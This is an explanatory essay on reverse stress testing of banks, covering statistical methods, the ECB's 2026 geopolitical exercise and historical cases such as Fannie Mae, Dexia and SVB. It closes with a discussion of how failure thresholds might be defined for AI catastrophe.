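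The bad paths formed two clusters. One was a downturn with low interest rates and many defaults, which any banker would have expected. The other arose because this portfolio's payments bunched at certain times, and a supervisor writing a single scenario for all banks would have no reason to include it.

Glasserman and colleagues start from past data and reweight it. They take past market movements and the loss that each would cause the current portfolio, discard the movements with losses below the threshold and average the rest. Because few movements remain, they also work out which other averages the data could support, by giving the remaining scenarios unequal weights. If there are n scenarios and the weights add up to 1, each set of weights gets a score:

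(n × w1) × (n × w2) × … × (n × wn)

With two scenarios and equal weights, the score is 1. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.96, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.36. The weighted averages whose score is not too low form a confidence region, and its shape comes from the data, not from an assumed bell curve. This method is called empirical likelihood.

The average still needs a correction because it covers losses at or beyond the threshold, while the most likely breach lies on the threshold itself. Market data often fit a kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme movements are more common than under a normal distribution. For this kind of distribution, Glasserman and colleagues multiply the average by about 0.80 to 0.86.

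They tried this on a basket of currencies, half of it in British pounds and the rest split evenly among the Australian dollar, euro, yen and Swiss franc. They used monthly data from February 2000 to December 2011 and set the threshold at the worst 5% of months. In the most likely loss scenario, the pound fell 4.4% against the US dollar and the Australian dollar fell 5.6%, but the yen rose 1.0%. The yen's rise makes money for this basket, but it appears in the scenario because the pound's worst months tended to be good months for the yen. Someone writing a scenario by hand would probably have made every currency fall.

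However, 5% of 143 months is only about seven observations. Glasserman and colleagues tested their confidence regions on simulated data. With ten observations, regions that should contain the true answer 95% of the time did so only 72–78% of the time with two factors and 25–31% of the time with five. With 500 observations, they did so close to 95% of the time. So the yen result is suggestive at best. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends the estimator to deal with this scarcity of extreme data.

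Glasserman and colleagues generate more scenarios than history provides by blending past extremes with random weights, then stretching the results away from their average. The starting data must contain some losses beyond the threshold, so the method cannot be used for a failure that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, unless someone can simulate it. A person can instead write the loss function from judgement. *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) combines a user-supplied severity function with a forecasting model that assesses plausibility.

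### What the assumptions decide

Plausibility in this search depends on an assumed distribution. Hurlin and colleagues show that changing the distribution does not always change the scenario. If the covariance matrix stays the same, replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, gives the same most plausible breach, but its probability can be very different. With two factors, a joint shock at a distance of 5.66 or more has a chance of about one in 9 million under the normal distribution and about one in 730 under a Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom and the same covariances. The choice of distribution could therefore determine whether a board can reasonably ignore the risk.

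Changing the correlation changes which scenario is most plausible. In the earlier example with the threshold of 6.5, a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5 would shift the most plausible breach from (1.75, 1.25) to (2.32, −0.46), so factor 2 would improve while factor 1 got worse. An analyst who estimated the correlation in calm years could therefore prepare the bank for a crisis in which factor 2 offsets some of the loss, when in a real crisis both factors might worsen together.

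Albanese and colleagues ran their simulation with two interest-rate models to see how much the choice mattered. The models gave similar results for an ordinary measure, the value of expected losses from trading partners' defaults, at $242 million and $248 million. But their estimates of the cost of capital, which depends on the extremes, were $275 million and $388 million. The breaking scenarios also differed. In one model, the danger came from low but mostly positive rates. In the other, a standard model called Hull-White, it came from rates as low as −3.5%. The researchers consider rates that low unrealistic and warn that a bank using Hull-White would pay for protection against something that cannot happen. One of them helped to devise the rival model, so their preference for it isn't neutral, but the results differ whichever model is right.

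An error in the failure threshold also passes straight through to the answer, and the 2026 framework contains one. Hurlin and colleagues want their threshold to match the fall of 300 basis points that the European Central Bank (ECB) set for its 2026 exercise. They define it as

R* = R0 × (1 − 0.03)

where R0 is the bank's starting CET1 ratio. This takes 3% off the ratio, not 3 percentage points. A bank that starts at 15% would "fail" at 14.55%, a drop of 45 basis points, when a 300-basis-point fall would take it to 12%. The correct formula is R* = R0 − 0.03.

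The error is easy to fix, and it doesn't affect the rest of the method because R* is an input. But anyone who used the published formula would get badly misleading results. If losses are proportional to the shocks, a breach 3 standard deviations away would appear to be only 0.45 away, and the chance of failure would appear to be about one in three instead of about one in 740.

The framework also measures the loss in each scenario at a high confidence level, not as an average. The measured loss is therefore above zero even with no geopolitical shock, and a strict enough confidence level could put the bank over the threshold before the search begins.

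Supervisors face a similar question about how severe their own scenarios are. An ECB analysis from November 2025 found that the 2023 adverse scenario was the most severe in the EU-wide stress tests. After adjusting for systemic risk, the danger of trouble across the whole financial system, it found that the 2025 scenario was slightly more severe.

No amount of computing can find a factor that the model leaves out. If the analyst in the earlier example with the product term never thought of factor 2, the model would be L = x1. The search would then correctly find that, in this model, factor 1 has to move 8 standard deviations for the bank to fail, but the real bank fails when both factors move by 2 standard deviations.

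Pritsker argues that supervisors' tests of bank lending run this risk. In 2015 the Federal Reserve's scenario for large banks' trading portfolios covered tens of thousands of variables, but its scenario for US lending used only 16. Studies he cites found that such broad economic variables explain bank profits only weakly, and that crises often begin before the economy turns down. He proposes simulating all the variables that banks use in their own risk models, then picking those that best explain when many banks get into trouble together. This would probably find factors that supervisors overlook, but not factors that are also missing from the banks' models.

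Glasserman and colleagues found an example of this when they reproduced a ranking of financial firms by how far their shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of market days between June 2006 and June 2007. The insurer American International Group (AIG), which the US government had to rescue in September 2008, ranked 100th. Its average fall was 0.71%, against 3.36% for the top-ranked firm. Statistical tests by Glasserman and colleagues confirmed with high confidence that nearly all of the top 50 firms ranked above AIG, so the main problem was that share prices in that year did not show the danger, rather than a shortage of data.

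## What happened when 110 banks ran a reverse stress test in 2026?

A ranking based on a year of share prices missed the danger at AIG. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, described the wider problem as the "risk assessment paradox" in *Evidence-based supervision* (Buch, 2025). Many analytical tools rely on past data, so they are least useful when supervisors most need to look ahead. Geopolitical risk, the danger from wars, sanctions, trade disputes and other clashes between states, is an obvious example because the next crisis may look little like the last.

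In 2026 the ECB had 110 of the banks it supervises write their own geopolitical scenarios, and it published the results on 31 July. Each bank had to find a scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. The ECB chose a reverse test because geopolitical events can affect each bank in so many ways. The exercise replaced a stress test that banks would otherwise have submitted in their yearly assessment of whether they hold enough capital.

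The EU-wide stress test, held every two years, instead gives every bank the same scenario. The 2025 test was the first to use an explicitly geopolitical scenario. *The impact of geopolitical risks on the resilience of banks*, by Haselmann, Heider and colleagues, found that this scenario hit smaller and less diversified banks hardest.

### Why 300 basis points?

The ECB based the figure of 300 basis points on past falls in bank capital (*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, ECB, 2026). Over the past 15 to 20 years, which include the financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, the median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points in years when an EU country's banking sector lost capital. The ECB therefore regards 300 as conservative but not excessively severe. It was a minimum, and about 20% of the banks chose a higher figure.

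The comparison is with whole banking sectors, and a single bank can lose far more than its sector. Half of the historical episodes were also worse than the median. So 300 basis points represents a bad crisis year but not an extreme one.

A fall of three percentage points would not break most banks either. The hypothetical bank from earlier sections would drop from 12% to 9%, still above its 7% hurdle. A bank that started at 10% would land on that hurdle. The ECB fixed the size of the fall and not the end point, so the same fall could bring one bank close to ruin and be merely painful for another. The exercise fits the Basel Committee's definition of a reverse stress test but is milder than the PRA's version.

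### The rules

Banks had to trace the damage through three channels:

- The financial market channel covers uncertainty and investors' reluctance to take risks.
- The real economy channel covers disrupted trade, disrupted commodity markets and economic uncertainty.
- The safety and security channel covers physical danger, conflict, cyberattacks and "hybrid" threats, such as sabotage by a hostile state.

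One event can involve all three. If a war closed a shipping route, share prices might fall, manufacturers might run short of fuel, and hackers on one side might attack the other side's banks.

The ECB did not let banks assume any government support beyond measures already approved, because it thought a prudent bank should not count on a rescue. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates.

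The ECB (2026) described the task in its press release as finding "plausible" scenarios, but according to its full results, each bank had to choose the scenario most relevant and material to its own business, not the most likely one. A bank could therefore comply without finding the most plausible breach. Hurlin and colleagues built a search method around this exercise that does look for the most plausible breach.

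### What the banks chose

Each bank could combine up to five triggers. The most common were military conflicts, supply chain disruptions (including energy), economic sanctions, loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. Among specific conflicts, banks most often mentioned an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the US, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

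Most of the damage in these scenarios came through the real economy. The main cause of the fall in capital was either loan losses or lower net interest income (the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays), depending on the scenario. Net interest income mattered most in scenarios where rates fell and long-term rates dropped below short-term ones. Banks with large trading operations also lost fees and trading income.

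The ECB also found that military conflicts did particular damage to loans in agriculture, accommodation and food services, while cyberattacks and loss of confidence hurt manufacturing and transport.

The published results show how often each trigger appeared, but not which triggers banks combined or whether the combinations did more damage than the triggers would have done separately. The exercise produced about 110 combined scenarios, but outsiders cannot tell from the results which combinations were the most dangerous.

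The ECB announced the exercise on 12 December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test* (2025). Hostilities broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026, an early test of the banks' choices. By June the trade press was critical, and Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs.

KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises banks, judged the banks more favourably. It reported that most had settled their scenarios well before the fighting began, but many had modelled a sharp rise in energy prices that drove companies out of business, raised unemployment and caused loans to default. That choice looked prescient when the war pushed up oil and gas prices.

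Banks that did not mention the Gulf could still have prepared for the right losses by planning for a different war. But the conflict also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms need. KPMG judged that few banks had enough data to work out how those shortages would spread along supply chains or which of their borrowers would suffer. A scenario that included only an energy price would have left out these losses.

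### A large shock has two explanations

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose 300 basis points. The ECB compared the shocks with the past behaviour of each variable, such as economic growth or house prices. If a bank needed a statistically implausible shock, the ECB thought that either the bank might have little risk or its model might respond too weakly to shocks.

A safe bank is hard to tell apart from one whose model underestimates losses. For the invented bank, a fall of 300 basis points in its capital ratio equals a loss of €1.5 billion. If it really loses €0.25 billion for each extra point of unemployment, a rise of 6 points is enough to cause that loss. If its model puts the loss at only €0.1 billion per point, the calculated rise is 15 points. That is nearly three times the increase in the Federal Reserve's severe 2026 scenario, so the board may conclude that only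 an absurdly deep recession could do this much damage. A safer bank that really does lose only €0.1 billion per point would submit the same answer.

A supervisor needs outside evidence to tell them apart. It could check whether the model would have predicted the bank's losses in past recessions, or compare the bank with others that hold similar loans. The ECB found signs of poor models. Some produced unusually large or small effects from changes in growth, unemployment or interest rates. Others produced results that moved in unexpected directions, such as a fall in loan losses.

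Assumptions about growth can hide risk in the same way. The ECB thought some banks were too optimistic about how much their business would grow during the crisis they had described. Income from new lending offsets part of the losses, so it takes a larger shock to push the bank to the threshold. The EU-wide test avoids this by assuming a bank's balance sheet stays the same size.

A common scenario would have made weak models easier to spot, because a bank with much lower losses than similar banks would stand out. When each bank writes its own scenario, the supervisor has to work out whether a difference in losses comes from the bank, its model or its scenario.

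### Capital and cash

The ECB also asked how each scenario would affect the bank's liquidity. The standard measure is the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the net cash it would expect to flow out over 30 days of stress. Regulators require at least 100%. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year, and the range for the middle half of banks fell from 175–204% to 150–185%.

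This is a small fall for banks that have just lost a large part of their capital. Some lenders and depositors withdraw their money when a bank's capital drops. If the bank has to sell assets cheaply to repay them, it loses more capital, and more lenders may do the same.

Suppose the invented bank has fallen to 9% and lenders withdraw nearly €10 billion. To pay them, it sells government bonds that it had valued at €10 billion for 5% less. That costs €0.5 billion. Government bonds usually add nothing to risk-weighted assets, so selling them does not lower the denominator, and the ratio becomes

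(4.5 − 0.5) / 50 = 8%

The withdrawals have turned a fall of 300 basis points into one of 400, even before anyone reacts to the new ratio.

The median alone doesn't prove that the banks were wrong, because some scenarios wear down capital slowly through lower interest income, which might not frighten depositors. The ECB judged that many banks had modelled the effect on liquidity reasonably. But several projected no meaningful liquidity stress despite losing capital. Some expected little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity, although other banks fell below 100% on that measure. The ECB concluded that many banks' stress tests do not capture the interaction between solvency and liquidity well.

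The order of the task may have contributed to this. Banks first found a scenario that cost them 300 basis points, then estimated its effect on liquidity. That order did not require them to go back and add the losses from selling assets in a hurry. A bank that included those losses might have reached the threshold with a much milder shock.

### Cyberattacks outside the threshold

Banks also listed up to five operational disruptions that their scenario could cause. They named cyberattacks most often, with 86 banks listing them and 57 ranking them as the main disruption. Forty-four banks named the failure of an outside supplier's services. Only 10 named damage to physical assets, even though military conflict was among the most common triggers.

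None of this counted towards the 300 basis points, which covered financial risks only, so even cyberattacks, the disruption banks mentioned most often, had no direct effect on that figure. They had some indirect effect, because several of the 24 banks that left cyberattacks off the list had assumed attacks on outside infrastructure and counted the resulting loan defaults.

In *Through the looking glass*, a newsletter article on the results, Leung (2026) criticised this part of the exercise as more qualitative and less rigorous than the rest. He argued that many banks would struggle to estimate how a cyberattack or fraud would affect their capital and liquidity, partly because their stress-testing teams were never meant to deal with non-financial risks. Including these risks in the threshold would have meant accepting cruder estimates, but leaving them out excluded combinations that reverse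 tests are meant to find, such as a recession and a cyberattack on the bank itself.

### The same rescue plan, many times over

Each bank had to explain what actions it would take if its scenario came true. The ECB sorted these actions by how much they depend on conditions outside the bank. The table lists some of the most common.

| Planned action | Share of banks | Dependence on outside conditions |
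|---|---|---|
| Strengthen IT resilience and cyber recovery | 74% | Low |
| Increase monitoring and early warning | 60% | Low |
| Suspend dividends or cut distributions | 59% | Partial |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Partial |
| Tighten lending criteria | 47% | Partial |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% | High |
| Change the interest rates on deposits and loans | 39% | High |
| Raise capital or issue shares | 22% | High |

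Where banks estimated the benefits, the actions recovered a material share of the lost capital. Most of the actions looked reasonable to the ECB when it considered each bank alone. But some banks had assumed that they could sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices in a crisis, when many other banks might be trying to do the same. Leung questions who would buy if everyone were selling.

Selling loans raises a bank's capital ratio only if the price is high enough. After the stress, the invented bank has €4.5 billion of capital and €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9%. It sells €5 billion of company loans that count in full towards the risk-weighted total. At a 2% discount, the bank loses €0.1 billion and its ratio rises to 4.4 / 45, or 9.8%. If two in five banks are selling and buyers want 15% off, it loses €0.75 billion and its ratio falls to 3.75 / 45, or 8.3%. Any discount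 above 9% leaves the bank with a lower ratio than if it had kept the loans.

Similarly, a bank that stops making new loans protects its own ratio, but if half of all banks stop, companies that relied on renewing their loans may default, and the losses spread to every bank that lent to them.

Cutting dividends is more dependable because it needs no buyer. But the ECB warned that banks may overestimate the benefit of cutting payouts and cancelling payments to investors if they don't understand how investors will react. Widespread cuts could also make investors less willing to buy new shares from the 22% of banks that planned to issue them.

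The ECB found this problem by comparing the banks' plans. Each plan looked sound on its own, so no bank could have found it from its own submission.

Leung also objected to one of the most popular answers, early warning. It is useful before a crisis, and he asked why so many banks listed it among the things they would do once a crisis had begun.

### A test that nobody could pass or fail

Every bank lost at least 300 basis points because the rules required it, so the exercise had no pass mark. The news service MLex nonetheless headlined its summary *Euro-area banks pass geopolitical scenario test but weaknesses remain* (MLex, 2026). El Español's *El BCE detecta un exceso de optimismo en algunas respuestas de bancos* (2026) led with the banks' excessive optimism about their rescue plans. The Luxembourg bankers' association called the findings "broadly constructive" in *ECB reverse stress test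 puts geopolitical risk into focus* (ABBL, 2026).

The ECB concluded that banks could generally produce economically meaningful scenarios. This is a judgement of their skill at stress testing, not of whether they would survive a war. The ECB will not use the results to change its capital guidance, the buffer it expects each bank to hold above its requirements. But shortcomings in how a bank runs its tests could affect its binding capital requirement, through the ECB's yearly assessment of the bank's governance.

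Banks vary in that skill, according to KPMG. Large banks often employ economists and political analysts but don't always connect them to the people who manage risk, while smaller banks often have none. KPMG sells advice on these matters, so it has some interest in finding gaps, but the ECB reached a similar conclusion, calling some banks' methods "rather rudimentary".

The exercise also gave no probability of failure. The ECB compared each shock with its own history, but that is not a substitute because it leaves out how the variables move together.

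In *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, Grünbichler (2026) argues that only a market could establish what insurance against losses from a geopolitical event should cost, and that no such market exists. A price would give boards a figure to compare with the cost of protecting themselves. But it would combine the likelihood of the event with whatever extra investors charge for bearing the risk, so it would not be a clean estimate of probability.

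## Have stress tests found the combinations that later broke banks?

Several older stress tests were followed by crises, so we can compare what supervisors included in the scenarios with what went wrong. We cannot yet do this for the banks' 2026 scenarios.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from US lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. In 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in mortgages. A 1992 law gave them their own regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. From 2002 they had to hold enough capital each quarter to survive a ten-year housing slump combined with a large rise or fall in interest rates. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company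 meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported far more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), rebuilt the part of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO, their regulator, had based the test's house prices on those in Texas and the neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. Prices fell 11% from peak to trough in that scenario, but almost 18% nationally in the real crash. The scenario's timing was also too mild, with prices rising 2% over the first ten quarters, when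 a new mortgage is most likely to default.

The model that turned house prices into defaults did at least as much harm. OFHEO estimated it on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, someone who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 the ratio was 16. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the old model the true path of house prices, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but the actual figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

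They then worked out when the test would have demanded more than the legal minimum of capital, 0.45% of the guaranteed loans.

| Version of the test | Required capital passes the minimum |
|---|---|
| Original model, original house prices | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Original model, actual house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated model, original house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
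| Re-estimated model with extra variables, actual house prices | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original version gave its warning in the quarter when the companies collapsed. Correcting only the house prices or only the model moves the warning three quarters earlier, while correcting both moves it at least eight quarters earlier. The extra variables, such as local unemployment, explain little of the difference, because they hardly change the date when used with the original house prices. The two errors therefore compounded each other, much as the shocks did.

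OFHEO also tested only the loans already on the books, which neither correction changes. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. As a result, even the corrected test implies that if the same crash had come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative".

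OFHEO had reasons for leaving the model unchanged. The law made it publish enough detail for anyone to run the test, so every change was cumbersome, and the two companies had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. Frame and colleagues don't consider the mild scenario a design fault in itself, because a test harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than the failures would.

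### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the EBA's predecessor, published stress test results for 91 banks. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the adverse scenario combined a rise in government borrowing costs with an EU economy three percentage points smaller after two years than in the benchmark. Only seven banks ended below the pass mark, a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6% (Tier 1 is a slightly broader measure than CET1), and together they were €3.5 billion short. Dow Jones Newswires listed them as one German, one Greek and five Spanish banks.

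Both Irish banks in the exercise, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland had to ask the EU and the International Monetary Fund for rescue loans, largely because of its banks, which were losing deposits and could no longer borrow normally in the markets.

CEBS did not directly test liquidity, so a loss of deposits could not make a bank fail the test. It included falls in government bond prices but applied them only to bonds in banks' trading books, which hold what a bank means to sell. Bonds that a bank planned to keep stayed at full value. Morningstar's *Europe's Banks Sail Through Stress Test* called the absence of a government default the exercise's most glaring deficiency.

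In Ireland, the banks and the state also weakened each other. CEBS counted €169.6 billion of government capital in the banks' ratios, worth about 1.2 percentage points, and described it as a stable part of them. That is reasonable if the government is sound. But Ireland had guaranteed most of its main banks' debts in 2008, so their losses weakened the state, and doubts about the state then drove more lenders away from the banks. The CEBS scenario included banks' losses from trouble for governments but left out the effect of banks' losses on the governments supporting them.

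The EBA made the next test somewhat harsher. In the scenario described in its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*, the economy falls four percentage points below the baseline, and banks must also set aside more money against exposures to governments and other banks. According to Shmeljov's slides, *The EU perspective on stress testing*, interest rates rise, and banks' funding costs increase by more than the income from their assets. Eight banks fell short, by €2.5 billion in total.

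Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender to local governments, comfortably passed the EBA's stress test in July 2011. By October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg were breaking it up. Dexia had used short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans and bonds, including southern European government debt. When the euro crisis worsened, its lenders stopped renewing their loans. Falling interest rates also forced it to hand over more and more collateral on the contracts it used to protect itself against rising rates. The EBA's test had assumed that rates would rise, and that funding would become expensive but never run out.

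### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from American technology firms and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022, and the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss of $1.8 billion. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and on 10 March California regulators closed it.

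Suppose the invented bank, with €100 billion of assets, €94 billion of deposits and €6 billion of capital, held only long-term government bonds, and a rise in interest rates cut their market price by 10%. If depositors stay, the bank can hold the bonds until they repay in full without recording the fall in price, though it may have to pay more interest on deposits in the meantime. If depositors leave while prices are still high, the bank sells bonds at full value and loses nothing. If prices fall and depositors withdraw €54 billion, the bank must sell bonds that cost €60 billion to pay them, and the €6 billion loss uses up all of its capital.

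The two shocks are not independent either. The rise in rates cuts the market value of the bonds to €90 billion, less than the depositors are owed, which gives any depositor who notices a good reason to withdraw before the others.

SVB failed the liquidity stress tests it had to run on itself. It had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's supervisory test, because it passed the $100 billion size threshold only in 2021 and its first test under the phase-in rules was due in 2024. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, notes that the Fed put part of the blame on the 2018 loosening of rules for mid-sized banks. The think tank would have pointed to inflation and the Fed's own rate rises. Both could be right, but an earlier supervisory test would probably not have helped, because the Fed's usual recession scenario had interest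 rates falling, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

SVB had made the same bet. The Fed's review, quoted in American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, found that the bank concentrated on "protection from potential rate decreases" and removed its hedges against a rise. SVB also had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, three times the average for similar banks. Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, had earlier told Congress that the vulnerability was "not apparent until the unexpected bank run", as reported in *Top banking regulator blames SVB collapse on 'mismanagement'* (Rugaber, 2023). The review was more critical of the Fed, concluding that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had done too little about the ones they found (Federal Reserve, 2023).

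The Fed's staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight. In a letter accompanying the review, Barr said the Fed would revisit its stress-testing and liquidity rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023).

### The American test of 2009

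Supervisors' usual example of a successful stress test is the Federal Reserve's 2009 exercise on 19 banks. In the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the banks lose $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario, and their loan losses reach 9.1%, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks had a combined capital gap of $185 billion at the end of 2008, but asset sales, conversions of other kinds of capital and better profits than expected cut the amount they had to raise to $75 billion. Nearly all the banks had enough capital in total, but those ten had too little of it in common shares, which absorb losses first.

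The ten had six months to fill the gap. The Treasury had set up a programme to supply any capital that investors would not, but it never had to use it, according to the *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Nine of the ten raised the money privately. GMAC, a car-loan company, could not, and took capital from the Treasury by another route. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that common equity at the ten had risen by more than $77 billion by November.

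The Treasury's backstop may have mattered a great deal even though it went unused. A supervisor who announces that a bank is short of capital, with no money on offer, may start the run it fears, and the GAO found observers who worried about this. The backstop let the Fed publish bad news safely, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test and how much from the backstop.

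In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to separate the two by measuring how far each bank's share price moved beyond what its usual relationship with the market would predict. In late February 2009 the Treasury explained the test's terms, and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, indicated that the government would not use the test to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks later found short of capital jumped, while the others barely moved. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell by 29 to 45 basis points relative to the stronger banks'. Investors therefore knew roughly which banks were weak more than two months before the results.

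The size of the gaps did seem to be news. When the results came out in May, shares in banks with larger gaps than investors had expected did worse than the rest. But this finding depends on the economists' estimate of those expectations, which they inferred from the jump in share prices in February. Without that adjustment, the size of a bank's gap explains almost nothing about how its shares moved. The sample also included only 18 listed banks.

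Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, though other researchers have found that the 2009 results had no effect on share prices. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found evidence that investors treat the results of the Fed's later annual tests as signals of resilience as well as clues to future dividends. Both teams worked for the Federal Reserve System, which ran the tests.

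The scenario was only partly right. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and that house prices would fall another 22%. Unemployment averaged 9.3%, but house prices fell far less. Mortgage losses depend on both, so the banks lost 1.9% on their main home loans that year, compared with the 3.5 to 4.25% that the GAO calculated by halving the Fed's two-year range. Credit card losses, which don't depend on house prices in the same way, were 10.1%, slightly above the range of 9 to 10%.

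None of this shows that a stress test can find a hidden combination. By early 2009 the housing crash, the recession and the freeze in lending were all under way, and the Fed had to estimate how much worse they could get. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment news site, cites a 2013 argument by Claudio Borio and co-authors that such tests give poor early warning but help in managing a crisis. The 2009 test and the cases before it fit that view fairly well.

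### Why the record is hard to read

Few banks fail in any year, so almost any test will look accurate. CEBS passed 84 banks in 2010 and most of them did not need a rescue soon afterwards, but a test that passed every bank would have scored nearly as well. Bank failures are more informative, but there are too few of them to tell a bad test from bad luck. Researchers also tend to study the failures rather than the banks that passed and had no trouble afterwards.

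Banks also change when they know a test is coming. The EBA's 2011 test counted any capital that banks raised by the end of April, and when the EBA published the results, it said banks had acted early to make sure they passed. The eight failures in July therefore understate how many banks would have failed in January. The test probably did some good by prompting banks to act, but we can't tell how much from the published pass rate.

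When a stress test's warning leads regulators to prevent a failure, it is hard to show afterwards that the warning was right. If OFHEO had run the corrected test in 2006 and enforced the result, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have had to raise a great deal of capital, charge more for their guarantees or buy fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues think this could have tightened credit and made the crisis worse. If it had instead saved the two companies, critics could have said the capital was never needed. It is similarly hard to judge the 2009 stress test. All 19 banks survived the two years it covered, perhaps because it made ten of them raise capital, or perhaps because the economy recovered and the government had made clear that it would not let them collapse.

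### Would a reverse test have caught them?

SVB is the clearest case of a combination that a reverse stress test could have found. At the end of 2022, its accounts disclosed about $15 billion of losses, not deducted from equity, on bonds it intended to keep. Shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. Anyone who started from the loss of that equity and worked back would soon have asked what could force the bank to sell those bonds, and the only obvious answer was a run on deposits. The people running the test might still have dismissed the scenario as too unlikely, since no large American bank had ever lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. Finding the scenario would not have been enough to save the bank, whose managers already knew that it was failing its liquidity tests.

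The model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac included house prices, the main risk factor, but a reverse stress test would still have gone wrong. Until late 2007, the original model did not push required capital above the legal minimum even with the house prices of the real crash. A reverse test built on it would have shown that only a fall of more than 18% could do so. National prices had never fallen that far in the available records, so the board would have felt safe.

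Starting from failure could have helped with the missing new loans, though. The auditors objected that nobody could forecast how many risky mortgages the companies would buy. A reverse test doesn't need that forecast, because testers can estimate how many such mortgages would ruin the companies, and the managers can compare that number with what they are buying.

The European tests left out the factors that broke the banks. The CEBS exercise had no variable for depositors leaving, and in neither year could a bank fail the test because nobody would lend to it, so no search of those scenarios could have found Ireland's crisis or Dexia's. The danger was already known, since lenders had refused to renew their loans to banks all over the world in 2008. But the supervisors had designed the tests to measure capital, and a reverse test with the same capital threshold would have missed the danger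 too. The PRA defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm, and using that definition would have made the supervisors ask what would cause Dexia's lenders to leave.

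## What would "failure" and "plausible" mean for AI?

Dexia's collapse showed how much the definition of failure matters. A reverse stress test for AI would need an agreed definition of failure and a record of past catastrophes from which to judge how plausible a future one is, but neither exists.

### Three places to draw the line

The earliest threshold is the point at which a developer can no longer show that its system is safe, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer's tests might no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or outside testers might keep finding ways around its safeguards. Testers can measure this within weeks, and it would probably happen often enough to build a record. This threshold resembles the PRA's threshold for banks, the loss of the market's confidence.

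The weakness of this threshold is that it depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with undemanding tests can easily keep showing that its system is safe, much as some banks in the ECB's exercise may have looked strong because their models responded too weakly to shocks. Someone other than the developer would have to set the standard of proof.

A later threshold is the point at which a country can no longer contain the harm. Governments already use numbers to classify disasters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that the UK's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

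The size of a disaster doesn't show whether a country can contain it. A country may recover from a £20 billion flood but lose control of a smaller epidemic that doubles every week. Testers could compare how fast the harm grows with how fast the country can respond. Suppose a country's hospitals have generator fuel for three days. They could cope with a cyberattack that cuts off the electricity for two days, or with one that disables the phone network. But if both happen together, and repair crews who can't call each other take four days to restore power, the hospitals will run out of fuel a day too early.

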